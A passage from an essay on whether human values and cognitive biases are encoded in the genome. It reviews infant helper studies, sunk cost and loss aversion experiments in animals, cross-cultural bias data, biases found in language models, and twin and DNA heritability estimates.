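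In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. The climber had bounced up and down at the top of the hill, which it reached only when helped, and babies may like bouncing. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not look steadily uphill, so infants might not have understood what it wanted. In her new experiment, infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes were fixed on the top, even without bouncing, but not when the eyes could roll about.

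Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated a later show by Hamlin and Wynn in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third slams it shut. In the original, 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper, but neither of the two new attempts reproduced this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed the earlier hill scene in animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

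Chance can produce a positive result in a small original study or a negative one in a small replication. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, therefore repeated the hill show experiment, with Hamlin as one of the project's leaders. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis.

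In the social version, 49.34% of the infants chose the helper. In the control version, where a lifeless object replaced the climber, 55.85% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. About 380 infants saw the social version, so the first figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If 60% of infants really preferred helpers in this procedure, a result as low as 49% would occur in roughly one study in 100,000.

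The original result is also unlikely to be luck. If infants chose at random, 26 or more out of 28 would pick the helper in fewer than two of every million experiments. Something else must differ between the studies, such as the details of the show, how the experimenters offered the toys, or the rules for deciding which infants to count. ManyBabies had to leave out 44% of the infants it tested, which shows how hard it is to get a clear choice from a baby.

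Lucca and colleagues concluded that the effect is "weaker, absent, and/or develops later than previously estimated". Hamlin, the paper's last author, was one of the three people who had reported the effect. She and her colleagues limited their conclusion to the hill show, and other methods have sometimes worked better. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* reports that 11-month-olds looked longer at a character who had helped someone with a ball. It suggests that the ball show may produce a larger effect than the hill show, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. The same infants had trouble with characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered, and judging character usefully would require handling such inconsistency.

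A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that about two in three infants preferred the helpful character across the published experiments. The true figure is probably lower, because laboratories are more likely to publish positive results. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which looks back on ten years of ManyBabies projects, says that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

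The youngest infants who seemed to favour helping were five days old. In 2025, Alessandra Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and a colleague reported that newborns looked longer at helpful than at unhelpful interactions between simple moving shapes, but not when control films showed no social interaction. This would be remarkable if it held up, since newborns have had almost no chance to learn what helping is. But looking longer at something is not the same as liking it, as the argument over snakes shows, and the finding needs a replication as large as that of the hill study.

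### How much the failed replication counts

The ManyBabies result is strong evidence against the claim that infants in their first year reach for the helper after watching the hill show, and it is weaker evidence against an innate moral preference in general. Innate traits can mature late, as adult teeth and sexual attraction do, and an infant who likes helpers might still not follow a scene with wooden shapes. But those who defend an innate preference on these grounds need to say at what age it should appear and in response to which cues, because otherwise no experiment with infants could count against it.

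A successful replication would not have shown that the preference was innate, either. As with the wish for approval, babies could have learned it from the adults who had fed them, picked them up and fetched things for them. If the preference develops after the first year, children have had even longer to learn it. The genome would then encode it only in the sense that it develops reliably, and no one has identified an innate detector of helpfulness that could start the process.

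In all three cases, the young respond to simpler cues than the things adults care about. Monkeys and infants seem to respond to a snake-like shape, and children to years spent in the same home or the sight of their mother with a baby. For helping, the cue could be as simple as one object moving another in the direction the second is looking. None of the experiments suggests that the genome encodes a complete adult value, and their results can be explained without the genome referring to a concept the child has not yet learned.

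The evidence for an innate part is strongest for responses to snakes, less secure for siblings and weakest for helpers. The access argument predicts this order, because a shape is easier for the genome to specify than a relationship, and a relationship is easier than an intention. But the experiments also get weaker in the same order, which could help explain the pattern. Researchers can raise a monkey that has never seen a snake. For siblings, they can only study unrelated people who happened to grow up together. For helpers, they can't test babies with no experience of being helped, because every six-month-old has needed help to survive.

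## Whether cognitive biases are written into the genome

Turner says that inherited circuits cannot detect certain thoughts, including two from research on biases: noticing a sunk cost and facing a decision that involves probabilities. If he is right, evolution could not have built a circuit that detects such a thought and then distorts the person's judgement. People still show biases in these situations, so something else would have to produce them.

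### What a sunk cost circuit would have to recognise

Suppose a woman has paid £60 for a concert ticket and wakes up with a fever on the day of the concert. A circuit dedicated to making her go would have to detect that she has spent money, that she cannot get it back, and that she is now deciding whether to use what she bought. If a friend offered to buy the ticket for £60, the cost would no longer be sunk, even though the ticket would look the same.

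The framing effect raises a similar problem. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described it as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. A circuit for this effect would have to recognise gains, losses and probabilities in a written story.

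The sunk cost effect could arise more easily, without any circuit that recognises sunk costs. Someone who gives weight to everything she has spent, recoverable or not, will also be swayed by sunk costs. The bias would then come from the brain's failure to distinguish sunk costs from recoverable ones, and the genome would only need to supply something general, such as a tendency to finish what one has started.

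One critic of Turner's essay thought that sunk costs and framing did not belong on his list. The critic could not see what it would mean for a brain to detect a sunk cost and then apply the bias, and suggested that such biases come from failures of imagination in a mind with limited computing power. Turner replied that this explanation fits too many possible biases, since limited computing power could just as well make people abandon projects too early because of what they had spent. Pope expected a more specific explanation, in which the way people learn makes these particular errors likely.

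### Three explanations without a dedicated circuit

Turner's objection is fair to the general idea of limited computation, but researchers have developed versions that make definite predictions. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths (2020) call their approach resource-rational analysis. They assume that people use the mental strategy with the highest value of

expected benefit of the decision − cost of the computation

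Anchoring is their best-known example. People often estimate an unknown number by adjusting from one they already have in mind, the anchor, and they tend to stop too close to it. Suppose the anchor is 64 units from the truth and each adjustment halves the error. The penalty is one point for each remaining unit of error and three points for each adjustment.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of adjusting | Total cost |
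|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 17 |

The best strategy is to stop after four adjustments, with the estimate still 4 units too close to the anchor. If time pressure raised the penalty for each adjustment to 10 points, it would be best to stop after two, leaving the estimate 16 units too close. The bias should therefore grow with time pressure and shrink when errors carry larger penalties. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues reported both effects in 2018.

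Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely (2011) offered a similar explanation of the sunk cost effect, based on limited memory. An investor may forget why she started a project but remember what it cost. A high cost then suggests that she once had good reasons, so it makes sense to continue. In their experiment, people who could see all the relevant information were less willing to finish a project when they had spent more on it. When people had to rely on memory, spending more made them more willing to finish, which is the usual sunk cost effect. This answers Turner's objection for one kind of sunk cost, because the theory predicts the direction of the bias and the conditions in which it appears.

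A second explanation is reward learning. Reward strengthens persistence that has usually succeeded, so a person or animal may persist even when quitting would be better. A third explanation is culture. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that people learn a rule against waste and apply it too widely. They thought that animals and young children were less prone to the error than adults. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of animal cognition, also mentions this explanation and notes that cultural factors should not affect animals.

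These explanations can overlap, since a learned habit may also save computation, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | In other animals | Across cultures | What should change the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated circuit | Present in related species without relevant experience | Present everywhere | Altering the circuit |
| Limited computation | Present where the limits are similar | Widespread | Time pressure, memory and stakes |
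| Reward learning | Present after suitable rewards | Varies with what pays off | The individual's history of reward |
| Culture | Absent | Varies with what people teach | Teaching |

### Waiting for food and videos

In 2018 Brian Sweis, Mark Thomas and David Redish at the University of Minnesota compared mice, rats and humans on closely matched tasks. Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans* describes how 32 hungry mice, and later 10 rats, moved between four feeding stations with different flavours of food pellet. At each station, the pitch of a tone signalled the length of the wait, up to 30 seconds. The animal could skip the offer or enter a waiting area, where the countdown began, and it could still leave before the food arrived. Human volunteers waited for videos of kittens, dancing, landscapes or bicycle crashes. Time was limited in all the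 tasks, so a long wait left less time to earn other rewards.

To measure the effect of past waiting, the researchers compared moments when animals had the same time left to wait. For example, an animal that has waited 5 seconds on a 15-second offer has 10 seconds left, as does one that has waited 15 seconds on a 25-second offer. In all three species, animals that had waited longer were more likely to stay. Time spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect, although it also used up session time.

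Mice show a pattern that looks like a sunk cost effect, and nobody teaches them not to waste things, so culture cannot be its only source. But it might not be a real sunk cost effect. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) argued in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that animals could produce the pattern while ignoring the time they had spent, because their motivation varies from one offer to the next.

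Suppose a mouse is keen on half its visits and reluctant on the other half. It always accepts the 15-second offer, but accepts the 25-second offer only when keen. With 10 seconds left in either wait, it gives up 10% of the time if keen and 30% if reluctant. It will then quit the shorter offer 20% of the time and the longer one only 10% of the time. Statisticians call this attrition bias. The longer waits include only keen visits, which makes it look as if past waiting caused the mouse to persist.

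Ott and colleagues simulated an animal of this kind. Its willingness to wait started at a random value around 18 seconds and drifted at random, and the animal left whenever this value fell below the time remaining. The simulation reproduced the main pattern, although no rule used the time already spent.

Redish, Abram and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, disagreed with Ott and colleagues about the cause in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022). When they made the simulated animal accept every offer, which reduced the link between long waits and high initial motivation, the effect was at least as strong. But this change leaves in place a second kind of selection that Ott and colleagues had described. An animal still waiting after 15 seconds is more likely to have had its willingness to wait drift upwards. Redish and colleagues count this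 drift as sensitivity to sunk costs because it builds up with time spent. That stretches the term, since the simulated animal decides only on its present willingness and the time left.

Their comparison with real animals is a stronger objection. The simulation could match the size of the effect in mice and rats only by getting wrong how the time remaining affected the animals' decisions to stay. This counts against that simulation, which Ott and colleagues offered as an illustration, but does not rule out attrition bias in the original data. Ott and colleagues proposed randomly changing the remaining wait partway through the countdown, so that the new wait would not depend on the offer the animal first accepted. In their simulation, this removed the apparent effect, which returned when they added a rule that past waiting increases willingness to wait.

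Redish and colleagues also found that the effect occurred mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the subject would usually accept for that reward. This was clear in every dataset but one of the six, which came from a group of people tested in person. They suggest that the effect arises when an animal or person reconsiders a bad choice.

*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports that the sunk-cost effect disappeared when people also had to watch for a button that subtly changed colour. A simple version of the limited-computation explanation predicts a stronger effect, because distraction leaves less capacity for working out when to quit. The result makes more sense if people have to notice the passing time before it can influence them.

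Genes could affect how sensitive an animal is to sunk costs without encoding a bias. Durand-de Cuttoli, Issler and colleagues (2025), in *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, used a virus to make neurons at the front of the mouse brain produce the RNA LINC00473. Once the waits became long, this increased sensitivity to sunk costs in females and reduced it in males. It also changed how the mice responded to earlier mistakes. A molecule with such varied effects probably alters how these neurons work in general, and seems unlikely to carry an instruction about sunk costs.

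### Pigeons and the history of reward

Pigeons allow a more direct test of reward learning because researchers can control which actions earn food. In 2005 Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino gave pigeons a key that delivered food after 10 pecks on half of the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth and 160 on the remaining eighth. Pecking a second key started a new trial. A new trial takes an average of 45 pecks to earn food, but after 10 pecks without food the current trial takes an average of 70 more, so the bird should start again. All the birds started again when the food key changed colour at that point, but three of the four kept pecking when it didn't.

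Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, objected that the persistent birds may not have known they were in a bad position, whereas people continue with failing projects even when the failure is obvious. The researchers therefore gave pigeons a choice between two keys whose colours showed how many pecks each required, sometimes after the birds had already worked on the one that required more.

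Birds with no relevant training chose the easier key. In the third experiment, each bird had some trials in which it worked on the demanding key and received long access to food. Three of the four birds then preferred the demanding key after working on it, but not when they chose without working first. Reward learning predicts this result. However, two earlier experiments with other reward arrangements had mostly failed to produce the effect, and the third changed both the amount of work and the amount of food, so it is unclear which mattered.

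*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned that a green light required 30 pecks and a red one 10. After 10 pecks at green, they could finish the remaining 20 or switch to red. They generally stayed with green, although this doubled the remaining work. Ten pecks is too little work for tiredness to explain much of this, but the birds had finished many green trials in training, so habit is a plausible cause.

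Monkeys also persist too long. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, Watzek and Brosnan (2020) had monkeys follow a moving target with a joystick. If a monkey had tracked the target for a second without a reward, it would have saved effort by starting again, but many continued to the end. The effect was weaker when a signal indicated that a long trial lay ahead, but it didn't disappear, so uncertainty explains only part of their persistence.

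These experiments suggest that persistence after an investment does not require human culture, but not that the same mechanism causes it in every species, or even in every human case. Psychologists usually test people with short stories about concert tickets or failing business projects, and *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) questions whether they all measure the same thing. Someone might finish a dull meal to avoid waste and continue a failing project to avoid embarrassment. If the causes differ in this way, there is no single sunk cost bias for the genome to encode.

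### Capuchins and losses

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos looked for it in capuchin monkeys in 2006. They taught the monkeys to exchange metal tokens for pieces of apple. One trader always showed a monkey one piece and handed it over. Another always showed two pieces but removed one before handing over the other. The monkeys received one piece either way, yet chose the first trader in about 79% of trades.

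In another test, both traders gave one or two pieces with equal probability. One started with a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other started with two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first trader about 71% of the time. The researchers argued that loss aversion might be innate and older than the human species.

Alan Silberberg and his colleagues (2008) pointed out that removing a piece of apple takes time, so food from the second trader arrived later. They ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and concluded that the delay could explain the preference without loss aversion. In 2011 Lakshminarayanan, Chen and Santos reported a different test, in which both traders added food in one condition and both removed it in the other. The monkeys preferred a safe trader when food was added and a risky one when it was removed, much as people do in the disease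 problem. A difference in delay explains this result less easily.

Even without the problem of delay, the 2006 results would not show that losses count for more than gains. Suppose a monkey expects the amount of food on display and responds to the difference between that amount and what it gets. It would prefer the trader who adds a piece to the one who removes a piece, even if it gave equal weight to gains and losses.

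The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which trains Byrnes's predictors, also uses the difference between an outcome and a prediction. A general learning mechanism might therefore make animals judge outcomes against expectations, without an inherited circuit for recognising a loss. But this explanation works only if the monkeys keep basing their expectations on the food they see, even after many trades have shown them what each trader usually does.

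### Differences between cultures

If a bias differed greatly between societies, that would be evidence against a fixed circuit. A famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a visual illusion in which a line with arrowheads pointing outward looks shorter than a line of the same length with arrowheads pointing inward.

Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits (1966) measured the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which angled fins at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, in many societies. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan discussed results from 16 of them in 2010. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal. For San foragers in the Kalahari, the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up among square rooms and straight-edged furniture learn to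 see such angles as corners, which distorts their judgement of length. On this view, the illusion is a by-product of a visual system that adapts to its surroundings.

Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this explanation in 2025. They pointed out that other animals, including fish and birds, also show the illusion, and that it persists when curves or dots replace the straight lines. People can also experience it through touch. Like the Ponzo illusion, it appeared in children who had just gained their sight through surgery, before they had time to learn from seeing corners. Amir and Firestone also argued that the older cross-cultural results were inconsistent.

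The evidence makes it unlikely that exposure to carpentered surroundings causes the illusion, though culture could still affect its strength. It does not show that the genome encodes a circuit for the illusion. The same error might arise in any visual system that estimates length in a certain way, which would explain why such different species share it.

Evidence about biases in decisions is mixed. Kai Ruggeri and his colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's classic choices between gambles with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 main patterns appeared again. But these countries all have markets, money and schools, so the results are weak evidence about people who grow up without them.

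Coren Apicella and her colleagues (2014) tested the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, for the endowment effect, a preference for something because one already owns it. They gave each person one of two similar items at random and offered to swap it for the other. Without the effect, about half should swap. About half did in isolated camps, but camps with more contact with tourists and markets showed the usual effect, with only about a quarter of people swapping. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is hard to explain if every human brain contains a circuit that produces this effect regardless of experience.

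### Biases in language models

Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, have no genome, so their biases must come from their design and training. Simon Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of every bias in at least some of them. Yang Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 18 biases that affect business decisions. The models responded much as people do in nearly half of the tests, but did not show the sunk cost effect.

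The setting can make a large difference to whether language models show a sunk cost bias. Emilio Barkett and colleagues (2025) let models invest more in a failing part of a company. Models deciding alone rarely did so. When several simulated colleagues of equal rank discussed the decision, they put more money into the failing part 99.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when their ranks differed. This pattern doesn't fit a fixed bias well, and is closer to how people in meetings talk one another into continuing.

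Language models probably show most of these biases because they learned from text written by biased people. That text also includes many descriptions of the classic experiments, so a model may be reproducing the answers that people gave. Human-like biases in language models therefore show that a system can acquire such biases from language, but not that people acquire them that way.

To find out which stage of training gives language models their cognitive biases, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky (2025) took models that had learned from different text and swapped the smaller sets of examples used to turn them into assistants. Across more than 30 biases, models with the same original training had more similar biases than models that shared only the later examples. This supports the view that most of the biases come from the original text.

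Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found an exception in moral dilemmas. Across 22 dilemmas, language models preferred doing nothing more strongly than a sample of 285 Americans did. In a second study, most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Comparisons with versions of the models that lacked the later training suggested that this training had caused both biases.

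The tendency to say "no" is the most informative of these results about whether biases are written into the genome. People do not have this tendency, so the models could not simply have copied it from them, and it is unlikely that anyone intended it. Training can therefore produce a systematic bias that nobody specified, although the process that produced this one may have no counterpart in human development.

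## What heritability shows about the origin of values

In September 2022 Turner and Pope published a general account called shard theory, which holds that values develop from crude reward circuits through learning. The next month the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that they had overlooked the evidence from genetics. He thought their theory was too close to the "blank slate" view, which attributes nearly everything in the mind to experience. Researchers who compare relatives find that political, religious and moral values are partly heritable. Miller concluded that Turner was wrong to call human values inaccessible to the genome.

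He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 human traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same home typically had little effect. Whether these findings count against Turner and Pope depends on what heritability measures.

### Falconer's formula

Heritability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people.

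The standard model divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the genetic share, *C* comes from surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, and *E* comes from everything else. If identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the correlations between twins should be

*r*MZ = *A* + *C* for identical twins

*r*DZ = *A*/2 + *C* for fraternal twins

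Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *A*/2. Doubling this gives Falconer's formula for heritability, *h*², which is another name for *A*:

*h*² = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)

Suppose researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and the answers correlate at 0.45 in identical pairs and 0.25 in fraternal pairs. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. *C* is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and *E* is the remaining 0.55.

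Several things can distort this estimate. If people treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their values, the formula counts the resulting similarity as genetic and overestimates heritability. If people with similar values tend to marry each other, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula underestimates it. *E* also includes measurement error, as Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023) point out in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, so a poorly designed questionnaire makes a trait look less heritable than it is.

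### Differences between people

Heritability is about why people differ in a trait, not why they have it. People grow two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer than two have lost one through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Similarly, if the genome gave everyone the same fear of death, and people differed in it only because of experiences such as bereavements and narrow escapes, the fear would be wholly genetic in origin but its heritability would be near zero.

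A trait can be highly heritable even when no gene encodes it. The philosopher Ned Block gave the example of earrings at a time when only women wore them. Whether someone wore earrings depended largely on whether they had two X chromosomes, so the heritability was high, but the chromosomes were linked to earrings only by social custom.

Heritability can change even when nobody's genes change. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance and everything else contributes 6, heritability is 4/10, or 0.40. If people's surroundings become more alike and the 6 falls to 2, heritability rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Anything that everyone in a study has in common adds no variance, so it isn't counted at all. One reader of Miller's essay pointed out that most twin studies take place within a single culture, so they cannot detect how that culture affects the values of all its members.

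Miller acknowledged that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits but not how those traits develop. His argument must therefore also assume that heritable differences in values would not arise if the genome supplied only reward circuits and learning rules.

### Twin studies of values and biases

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values, such as concern for others, achievement, tradition and independence. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but leaving out the non-significant estimates probably makes values look more heritable than they are. The family environment generally had weaker effects, while experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

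Children's values show a similar pattern. *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) cites a study of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Parents and children had similar values mainly because they shared genes, but most of the differences between people came from experiences that family members did not share.

The results for moral judgements are less consistent. In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed two twin samples totalling 2,020 people. They estimated heritability at 49% for a group of moral concerns about individuals, such as harm and fairness, and 66% for a group about loyalty, authority and purity. However, *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that an earlier test of moral foundations theory found little genetic influence. Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, blamed the way that test measured moral concerns.

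Another of Bates's studies used questions about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, the study compared 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for an impartial commitment to everyone's well-being and 42% for a willingness to harm some people for the greater good.

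Biases are heritable too. Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies*, surveyed more than 11,000 Swedish twins. They found moderate heritability for loss aversion, default bias (the tendency to stick with the existing option) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). The data also suggested that genes affect some of these biases partly through cognitive ability.

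Susan Pinker's newspaper column *Problem Solving* (2014) explains how the researchers measured default bias. Sweden had recently ended its telephone and electricity monopolies, so the researchers asked the twins whether they had switched provider. About half had not. The tendency to stay with a provider is partly heritable, even though the genome is very unlikely to contain a circuit for recognising electricity companies.

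Estimates can depend heavily on the method. In an experiment with real payments, Kettlewell and colleagues found that genes explained 36% to 48% of the differences in risk aversion, compared with 25% when they pooled earlier studies. They corrected for inconsistent answers, which may account for much of the gap. In their preferred model, genes explained none of the differences in impatience about money, and the family environment explained 33%. When they did not adjust for risk aversion, genes accounted for the family's share instead.

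### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA. They take many unrelated people and test whether those with more similar DNA also have more similar traits. For a long time these estimates were far lower than those from twins, a gap that geneticists call missing heritability. The largest study of risk tolerance, with more than 900,000 people, estimated its heritability at 5%. This estimate was low partly because the study relied on a single question about willingness to take risks. A combined measure of several risky behaviours gave 16%.

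Most such studies cover only common genetic variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, so it also included rare variants. Across 34 traits and diseases, these data accounted for about 88% of the heritability that the researchers estimated from family relationships.

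Other studies use chance differences within families. Full siblings share half of their varying DNA on average, but the amount varies by chance between pairs. If pairs who share more are also more alike, differences between families cannot be the reason. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev compares the whole-genome results with a 2025 study of siblings and a 2018 study of Icelandic families. All three give an average heritability of about 30%.

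Some family studies try to isolate the direct effects of a person's own common genetic variants from the influence of parents' genes on upbringing. Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* reports the median that the psychologist Eric Turkheimer calculated for 17 behavioural traits in one such study, by Tan and colleagues.

| Method | Traits | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
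| Twins, 2015 meta-analysis | 17,804 of many kinds | 49% on average |
| Whole genomes, siblings and Icelandic families | 14 to 34 per study | About 30% on average |
| Direct effects of common variants | 17 behavioural | 4.8% (median) |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies in the second row include many physical traits and the last row leaves out rare variants. In *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, Alexander says that both sides welcomed the whole-genome study but disagreed about what it showed. Those who trust family studies can point out that DNA now accounts for most of the heritability those studies find. Their critics can reply that if 30% is 88% of the total, the total is only about 34%, well below the twin average.

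Gusev thinks twin studies exaggerate heritability because they count some effects of upbringing as genetic. Suppose a child develops a peanut allergy only if they carry a certain variant and also grow up in a home without early exposure to peanuts. Identical twins share both the variant and the home, so they always match. Fraternal twins share the home but often not the variant, and their correlation is half as high. Falconer's formula then gives a heritability of 100%, although feeding the children peanuts early would have prevented the allergy.

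Values could develop in the same way. If a variant made people devout only when they grew up in a religious home, a twin study would attribute the whole effect to genes. Alexander doubts that such cases explain much of the gap. He argues that adoption studies, in which children grow up apart from their biological parents, give similar figures to twin studies.

Few of the newer DNA studies have measured abstract values, so the twin estimates for values could be much too high. However, every figure in the table is above zero.

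### Replies to Miller

Turner had already answered a similar objection about biases by pointing to mathematical skill. This skill is heritable, but our ancestors had no need for algebra, and the genome probably doesn't hard-code mathematical skill. Genes might instead improve learning in the brain regions that usually come to handle mathematics, or change how neurons there first connect. Turner expected similar explanations for the heritability of biases.

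Pope was surprised that Miller had read shard theory as a blank slate theory. He roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes can influence values, given that they cannot refer directly to learned concepts. It does not predict a particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He also saw no reason why everyone should have the same reward circuits. Breeders have produced tame foxes through many generations of selection, which he took as a sign that foxes differ genetically in what they find rewarding. He expected the same of people.

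Miller objected more broadly to the access argument, saying that evolution does not need to translate an adult brain back into DNA because selection keeps the variants that build better animals. If the argument worked, he wrote, evolution could not have produced a heart or a spine either. But the genome can guide the development that gives heart cells their roles, whereas the neurons that represent "death" acquire that role through experience. Pope compared this constraint to the way chemistry limits what can happen inside a cell. Cells work within those limits, and knowing the chemistry helps to explain how.

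Miller also argued that if values were mostly learned, heritability should fall as people grow up and gain experience. It often rises instead. He cited a review that put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood.

Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, was not surprised by this. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. If she never hears such ideas during a sheltered childhood, she won't hold them. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she has probably come across them and liked them. Pope made the same point about artificial systems that learn from reward. A new system acts at random whatever its reward function is, and the reward shapes its behaviour more and more as training continues.

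Innate rewards can also change with age. Byrnes gave the example of sex drive, which increases at puberty because the body matures, without requiring learning. A value that first appears at 15 could therefore depend on an innate drive that was absent at 5.

He distinguished these innate rewards from the things people learn to like. He likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour and presumably thousands of other things, but he does not have a gene for each. Genes that affect taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty help explain why he likes the river, though he would probably like it a bit more if he had had his first kiss there. He guessed that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

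### From a gene variant to a value

The replies to Miller imply a chain of causes from a gene to a value. Risk aversion is a useful example because researchers have looked for the genes involved. *The Genetics of Risk Aversion* (Molins, Sahin and Serrano, 2022) reviewed 23 studies and linked risk aversion to gene variants that affect dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals that carry signals between neurons. The most risk-averse people tended to have variants associated with lower sensitivity to dopamine.

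Suppose Maya and Tom both try unfamiliar foods and talk to strangers. These experiments go well 60% of the time and badly 40%. Maya's brain registers a good outcome as +1 and a bad one as −1, so her average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Tom has a genetic variant that reduces the reward from good outcomes to 0.6 but leaves bad ones unchanged, so his average is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.04.

The learning rule in Byrnes's theory brings each person's expectation close to their average. Maya comes to look forward to unfamiliar things, and Tom comes to avoid them slightly, which gives him fewer chances to discover the ones he would enjoy. After some years he may say that he values security and tradition. An identical twin would have the same variant and would tend to develop similar values. A twin study would then find that valuing security is heritable, although nothing in Tom's DNA refers to the concept of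 security.

Researchers have not established this chain for any real variant. Molins and colleagues warn that the studies they reviewed differ greatly and often lack proper controls. The study of more than 900,000 people also weakens the case for the dopamine step. It linked 99 places in the genome to risk tolerance but found no evidence of a special role for the genes that earlier researchers had suspected. Its results pointed to glutamate and GABA, which are other signalling chemicals. A real chain would probably start from thousands of variants with tiny effects.

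Some evidence suggests that general temperament can affect many values at once. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used people's DNA to calculate a score that predicts neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. They compared this score with Schwartz's values, which he arranges in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The association between the score and the values rose and fell smoothly around the circle. One inherited tendency could produce this pattern by making some values more attractive and their opposites less so, without separate genes for each value.

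### Direct encoding or learning

Twin and DNA studies rule out the blank-slate view that genes make no difference to what people value. They also count against any theory in which everyone starts with identical drives and learning rules and differs only because of experience, but Turner and Pope don't hold either view.

Heritability studies cannot show whether genes affect values through direct encoding or through learning. If the genome encoded a detector for unfairness, variants that changed the detector's sensitivity would make concern about unfairness heritable. If people learned the concept and innate rewards made them care about it, variants that changed those rewards would also make the concern heritable. Both theories predict heritability above zero, so finding it is hardly evidence for one over the other. Turner asked Miller a similar question about evolution, whether anyone would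 notice the difference between a world in which it could select directly for an abstract fear of death and one in which it could not.

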